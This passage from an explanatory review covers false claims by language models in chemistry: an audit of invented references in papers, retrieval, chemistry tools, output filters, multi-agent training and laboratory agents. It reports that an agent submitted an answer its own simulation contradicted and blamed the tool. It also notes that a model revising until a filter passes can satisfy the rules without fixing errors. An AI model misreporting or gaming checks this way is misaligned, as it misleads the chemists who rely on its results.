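|---|---|
| Search for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two databases of research papers | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini removes entries that are not academic references | 2.33% |
| GPT-4o-mini extracts the remaining titles again, followed by a second search | 1.54% |

They then looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some real references had no match, even before chatbots became common, because their formatting was garbled or their sources were obscure. The share without a match was roughly stable until late 2022, so the researchers treated that level as the normal error rate and counted only the excess. If the share had risen from 1.0% to 1.4%, they would have estimated that 0.4% of references were invented, without claiming to know which ones.

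| Collection | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December. "About 150,000" better reflects the precision of the estimate, because the data end in August and the PubMed Central figure is based on a 10% sample. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, so most of the invented references are in journal articles rather than preprints.

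The true figure could well be higher, because a reference with a real title but the wrong authors passes the check. So does an invented title that several papers have already cited, because the researchers accepted repeated citations in Google Scholar as evidence that a work exists. The evidence suggests that language models caused the excess over the old error rate, though it could also have other causes. Invented references were more common in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields), and in individual papers with more such signs.

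The audit does not give a separate figure for chemistry. Rates were highest in the social sciences and computing, and chemistry papers probably differ from both.

Most of the affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by 0.1 points. This pattern suggests that authors asked a model for references and used some of its suggestions without checking them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found no formal citations in 3,030 model answers to prompts that didn't request any, so the risk seems to arise mainly when a user asks for citations.

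Affected papers tended to have less experienced authors, as in Lille. On arXiv, their senior authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. Small teams also had higher rates than large ones, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list.

A reference may be invented even if the reader recognises an author's name. When an invented reference named an actual researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications than the researchers named in comparable real references. Invented references also tend to list fewer authors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* describes a program that uses such features of the text to detect them. Given one real and one invented citation, the program ranked the invented one as more suspicious about 83% of the time, even for models whose output it had not been trained on.

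Neither moderators nor journals caught most of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected, and the estimated rate of invented references in them reached 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators therefore rejected many of the worst cases, although they do not systematically check references. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through.

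To test journal review, the researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and checked the published versions. They estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Rates were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least influential tenth. Among the rest, influence made no consistent difference.

Checking a reference may also become harder. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for publications that do not exist. A chemist who searches for a doubtful title may find it listed only because another paper contains the same invented reference.

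## Do databases, tools and outside checks remove the false claims?

A developer can have a chemistry assistant search documents before answering, let it call chemistry software, or discard answers that fail a program's check. Each method removes some false claims, but others remain because the model still chooses what to look up, interprets the result and writes the answer.

### Retrieving documents

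In retrieval-augmented generation, a program splits a collection of documents into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It turns the user's question into a similar list, finds the passages whose lists are closest to it and adds those passages to the prompt. The model then writes an answer based on those passages, usually with citations.

Searching a collection of documents helps most with facts that appear only once or never in the training data. Asked for the melting point of 4-acetoxybenzoic acid, an assistant could copy 193 °C from a supplier's page instead of guessing. But the collection may lack that page, or the search may return the page for aspirin, an isomer of the compound, instead. The model may also copy the wrong row of a table, or the source may be wrong.

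OpenScholar, one of the scientific models tested on SciFactCheck, was designed to work this way. Akari Asai and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, gave it passages from 45 million open-access papers. It retrieves passages, reranks them with a second model and drafts an answer with citations. It then comments on its draft, searches again if more evidence is needed, and revises. Finally, it checks that statements that need a citation have one.

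Asai and colleagues reported that GPT-4o without retrieval invented 78–90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citation accuracy was on a par with that of human experts. The first figure is the share of cited papers that do not exist, whereas citation accuracy measures whether the cited passages support the statements attached to them. Retrieval can nearly eliminate invented papers because the system cites entries from its own index, but it can't guarantee that the cited passages support the statements. A sentence giving aspirin's melting point as 193 °C might cite a real paper about an isomer, and searching for the paper's title would not reveal the error.

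On SciFactCheck, where the prompts supplied no documents, OpenScholar had a lower citation score than its base model.

Retrieval moderately improves answers to chemistry questions in general. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (2025) combined five search methods with eight language models and found an average relative improvement of 17.4% over answering directly. At that rate, a model that got 50% right without documents would get about 59% right with them, so most of its errors would remain.

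Searching a database through a chatbot adds another source of error, because the wording of the request can affect which facts come back. *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks* tested how well GPT-4o fetched data from PubChem, a public database of compounds. Requests to "show" or "list" the data tended to work better than requests to "analyze" or "retrieve" them, which often produced different information or code that didn't run.

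### Calling chemistry software

To use a tool, a model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a function and a SMILES string. A program runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-4 to 18 expert-designed tools to build ChemCrow, the best-known early example. ChemCrow planned and carried out the syntheses of an insect repellent and three organocatalysts, which are small organic molecules that speed up reactions. These syntheses are evidence at the highest of the five levels of correctness, though for only a few compounds. They are evidence about the whole system because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, a route that a language model obtains from a synthesis-planning program reflects both the model and the program.

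Tools also make mistakes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the prediction errors of chemistry tools as a limit on the agents that use them. RDKit calculates a molecular weight exactly, but a program that predicts a reaction's product, such as the Molecular Transformer, gives only a likely answer. The language model receives both kinds of result as text, with nothing to mark the prediction as less certain unless the developer adds a warning.

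In *Augmented and Programmatically Optimized LLM Prompts Reduce Chemical Hallucinations*, Reed (2025) measured how much such help improves a simple prediction, a molecule's topological polar surface area (TPSA). Drug researchers use TPSA to estimate how easily a compound crosses membranes. In the version Reed used, it is the sum of fixed contributions from groups containing nitrogen or oxygen. Aspirin has two double-bonded oxygens (17.07 each), an ester oxygen (9.23) and a hydroxyl group (20.23), so its TPSA is 63.6 square ångströms.

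Reed gave GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, several aids. RDKit listed the functional groups in each molecule, and the prompt included the number of nitrogen and oxygen atoms and the published contribution of each group. A separate program tried different instructions and worked examples over 25 rounds and kept the best combination. The model returned a list of contributions, and ordinary code added them up, because language models can make arithmetic mistakes.

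The table gives the errors on 140 test molecules. The root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| What the model received | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question | 62.34 | 52.06 |
| All the aids | 11.76 | 6.39 |
| All except the list of functional groups | 13.21 | 8.22 |
| All except the table of contributions | 16.01 | 11.47 |
| Neither the list nor the table | 16.99 | 13.53 |

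The plain question produced almost useless answers. The median TPSA in Reed's data was 44.3, so the average error was larger than a typical value. With all the aids, the error fell by about four-fifths. (Reed's preprint of the same title gives a fall from 59.41 to 7.44.)

About 90% of the improvement remained without the list and the table, although they seem to be the essential chemical information. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the rest of the prompt, including the optimised instructions and examples. The model may have failed on a plain question largely because it did not apply a method it could follow when prompted.

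Training on related properties did not enable DrugAssist to predict topological polar surface area (TPSA) accurately. The model was fine-tuned on over a million examples of molecules and their properties, but these did not include TPSA, and its predictions had a root-mean-square error of 177.59.

The remaining error is harder to excuse because RDKit can calculate TPSA directly. A chemist who needed the value would use that function instead of a language model. Reed's test is more informative about properties that no such function can calculate, but the tools would also help less with those.

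### Rejecting answers that fail a check

A developer can also let the model answer freely and discard whatever fails a test. *VALID-Mol* (Malikussaid and Nuha, 2025) describes such a system. A chemist enters a molecule and a goal, such as better solubility. The model proposes a modified molecule and a route to it, and a program extracts the SMILES strings. The program checks each string for illegal characters and unmatched brackets, then has RDKit try to build the molecule. If any molecule on the route fails, the program discards the whole suggestion.

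The reported rise from 3% to 83% came from rewriting the prompt, before this filter was applied. Malikussaid and Nuha looked at why answers failed, changed its instructions and tested again.

| Prompt | Correct format | Valid molecules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain request | 15.8% | 17.5% | 2.8% |
| With a set layout | 39.5% | 41.6% | 16.4% |
| With chemical requirements | 58.7% | 62.5% | 36.7% |
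| With explicit rules and any number of steps | 90.7% | 91.7% | 83.2% |

They did not count the answers that met both conditions. The last column is the product of the other two, which is correct only if format and validity are unrelated. If answers that meet one condition tend to meet the other, the true share for the plain request could be as high as 15.8%, rather than 3%. The 83% for the final prompt is fairly secure, because the true share must lie between 82.4% and 90.7%.

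Fine-tuning also contributed to the final result. The model in all four rows was Ministral-8B, already fine-tuned on 3,500 chemical examples. With the best prompt but no fine-tuning, only 50.3% of Ministral-8B's molecules were valid. Malikussaid and Nuha later described the test as a narrow benchmark of simple modifications. On the harder tasks in their next study, fewer of the fine-tuned Ministral-8B's molecules were valid.

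Filtering the outputs with RDKit raised the share that were valid from 83.2% to 99.8%. The filter did this by removing nearly all the invalid answers, so a chemist still gets only about 83 valid answers from every 100 generated. The increase was also almost guaranteed, because RDKit was used to measure validity as well.

The filter also lets through valid molecules with unworkable routes. With the final prompt, 91.7% of the molecules were valid but only 60.5% of the routes were judged feasible. Removing the invalid 8.3% would raise the feasible share to only about 66%, even if every rejected answer had an infeasible route. The program's check of the reactions is weaker still, because it accepts any description of at least five characters, even one that names no reaction. Malikussaid and Nuha acknowledge that the check does not establish whether a reaction would work.

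In one of Malikussaid and Nuha's own examples, the model proposed adding a hydroxyl group to a pyridine ring to make a drug candidate more soluble. The route first puts a bromine next to the ring's nitrogen with a standard brominating agent, then applies mCPBA, a strong oxidant. Malikussaid and Nuha call the route feasible, but a chemist would have good reason to doubt it. Pyridine resists this kind of bromination, and when it does react, the bromine usually goes to a different position. The molecule also contains a piperazine ring, whose nitrogens mCPBA readily oxidises. The plan could therefore fail at both steps even if every structure on the route is valid.

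A filter can test more than validity. XtalPi's SureRoute, for example, checks for competing reactive groups. But a filter catches only the faults its rules describe. If a model can keep revising its answer until it passes, it may learn to satisfy the rules without correcting the error, as when MolLean's model dropped the chloride from a salt.

*General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review, notes that reported gains in chemical optimisation often depend on narrow tests, extensive processing of the output or access to outside predictors, which makes it hard to tell how much the language model itself contributed.

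### Several agents preparing the training data

*Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination* (Liu, Bie and colleagues, July 2026) describes G-Frame, a method in which several language models work together, mostly to prepare training data. The resulting model, OmniChem, answers from its own weights like any other fine-tuned model.

In most of the "team game", each agent's output becomes the next one's input. Some agents clean the text of about 500,000 chemistry papers and 1,000 books. Others act as teacher, student and supervisor, writing, assessing and correcting questions and answers with access to the source literature. This produced 199,589 question-and-answer pairs and 363,045 reasoning traces. Another agent adjusts the training settings as results come in.

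OmniChem, a 7-billion-parameter model, had a hallucination rate 79.46% lower than its base model's on ChemJudge, a set of 471 open questions that the researchers wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro deducted one of ten points for each hallucination it found in an answer, or all ten if the answer was irrelevant. Doctoral researchers reviewed the deductions without knowing which model had written the answer, and their judgment overrode Gemini's. Their review makes the score more credible than one from a language model alone.

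The reduction is relative, so if the base model lost half its points, OmniChem would lose about 10%. The score also does not measure how much an answer says, which favours short answers with few claims. A version of ChemJudge with a different judge guided the training, so the developers were partly optimising for the test's own criteria.

Another of their tests suggests that OmniChem still guesses. It got 79.45% of 253 multiple-choice questions right. The researchers then removed the correct option from about half of the questions, so that the right response was to choose none, and its score fell to 62.08%. If it did as well as before on the unchanged half, it would have got only about 45% of the altered questions right and picked a false answer on the rest.

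One of the sample answers, which Liu and colleagues call chemically accurate, also contains an error. It concerns the Diels–Alder reaction, in which two molecules join to form a six-membered ring. The answer says that the molecules form "a new bond", but they form two new bonds to each other. G-Frame may well reduce false claims, but an assistant trained with it still needs the same outside checks.

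### Agents in the laboratory

Tools can help only if the model acts on what they return. In April 2026, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues tested this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, using agents, which are language models that call tools repeatedly to complete a task. They ran the agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science, with over 90 tools.

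In one task, the agent has to identify the metal ions in a solution. It can add reagents, measure the pH, do flame tests and separate solids, and a program calculates the results. The sample is limited, so careless experiments use it up. In another, the agent works out an unknown molecule's structure from its spectra. Other tasks mainly require following a procedure, such as running a simulation of molten silica.

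Agents did well on the guided procedures, and the best scored close to the maximum. But no agent reached 60% on the hardest versions of the identification tasks.

To see how the agents worked, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and mark the links between them. The sample was 619 tasks according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* and 626 according to the paper's appendix. Agents left evidence unused at least once in 68% of the runs, made an untested claim in 53%, and formed a new hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in 26%.

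In two runs, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 disregarded correct output from its tools. In one, it asked a tool for molecules with the right formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one, but ignored the list and tried structures of its own. In the other, it proposed an ester with an isopropyl group and simulated the spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had three. The agent concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer and attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation.

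The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which no evidence contradicted the agent, so agents did not necessarily disregard contrary evidence in the other 74%. An "untested claim" is a hypothesis with no test linked to it, though it may still have had some evidence behind it. A long run counts towards the 68% even if only one result went unused.

The labelling may also exaggerate the failures. Claude was told to leave out any link it was unsure of, and a missing link could make evidence count as unused or a claim as untested. It also had to label every tool result as evidence, apparently including messages that a file had been saved. This may help explain why the rate of unused evidence was highest in procedural tasks (82%) and lowest in tasks that depend on testing hypotheses (60%). Three experts checked 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but reviewing existing labels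 is better for finding wrong links than missing ones.

Even so, the low scores on the identification tasks don't depend on the labels. Neither do the results of a second experiment, in which the researchers started agents partway through an earlier run. In the procedural tasks, just one or two steps from a successful run improved the results. When identifying ions and molecules, agents improved only if they received nearly the whole solution. When they received the last steps of a failed run instead, their success rate fell to 12% or less. They had trouble abandoning a wrong line of reasoning, even though they could still use every tool.

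Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model cannot repair these faults. In their statistical analysis, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of software for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple software designs, one that prompted the model to write out its reasoning and one that did not, so the result is weak evidence about more elaborate designs.

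A design could leave some decisions to code instead of the model. Reed's code added up the contributions, so the total didn't depend on the model's arithmetic, and VALID-Mol's filter discarded invalid molecules without input from the model. Similarly, a program could reject any structure whose hydrogen count conflicts with the spectrum. This works only when someone can write the rule in advance, which is much harder for decisions such as which experiment to do next.

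### Do newer models use evidence better?

The April study used three models: GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and GPT-OSS-120B (2025), an open model from OpenAI. All three are old by late-2026 standards. The table shows the share of runs with each pattern.

| Pattern | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence left unused | 77% | 35% | 81% |
| Untested claim | 44% | 72% | 48% |
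| New hypothesis after contrary evidence | 21% | 13% | 41% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 78% | 82% | 57% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model, changed its position after contrary evidence about twice as often as GPT-4o, but left evidence unused slightly more often. It also called more tools than the other models, so it had more results that could go unused. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret because 41% of its runs contained badly formatted responses.

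The study included GPT-OSS-120B, which writes reasoning before it answers, so Science News is not quite right that nobody has yet tried reasoning models on these tasks. But the study tested none of the stronger reasoning models released since.

Two later studies suggest that newer models can revise their beliefs well under the right conditions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models update probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose two ions are equally likely to be in a sample, and a flame test gives a certain colour 90% of the time with one and 10% of the time with the other. If the colour appears, the first ion's probability should rise from 50% to 90%. Models that answered without reasoning broke the rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities when the problem determined them, and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence.

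A laboratory agent has to notice that a result bears on its hypothesis before it can calculate anything. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only had to plan its work proposed and tested hypotheses, but never stated a belief and updated it with the results. When a protocol required it to record its confidence in each hypothesis and tie every change to a specific piece of evidence, it did so, and its confidence both rose and fell. The agent set these confidence levels itself, so the record does not show whether it revised its beliefs by the right amount.
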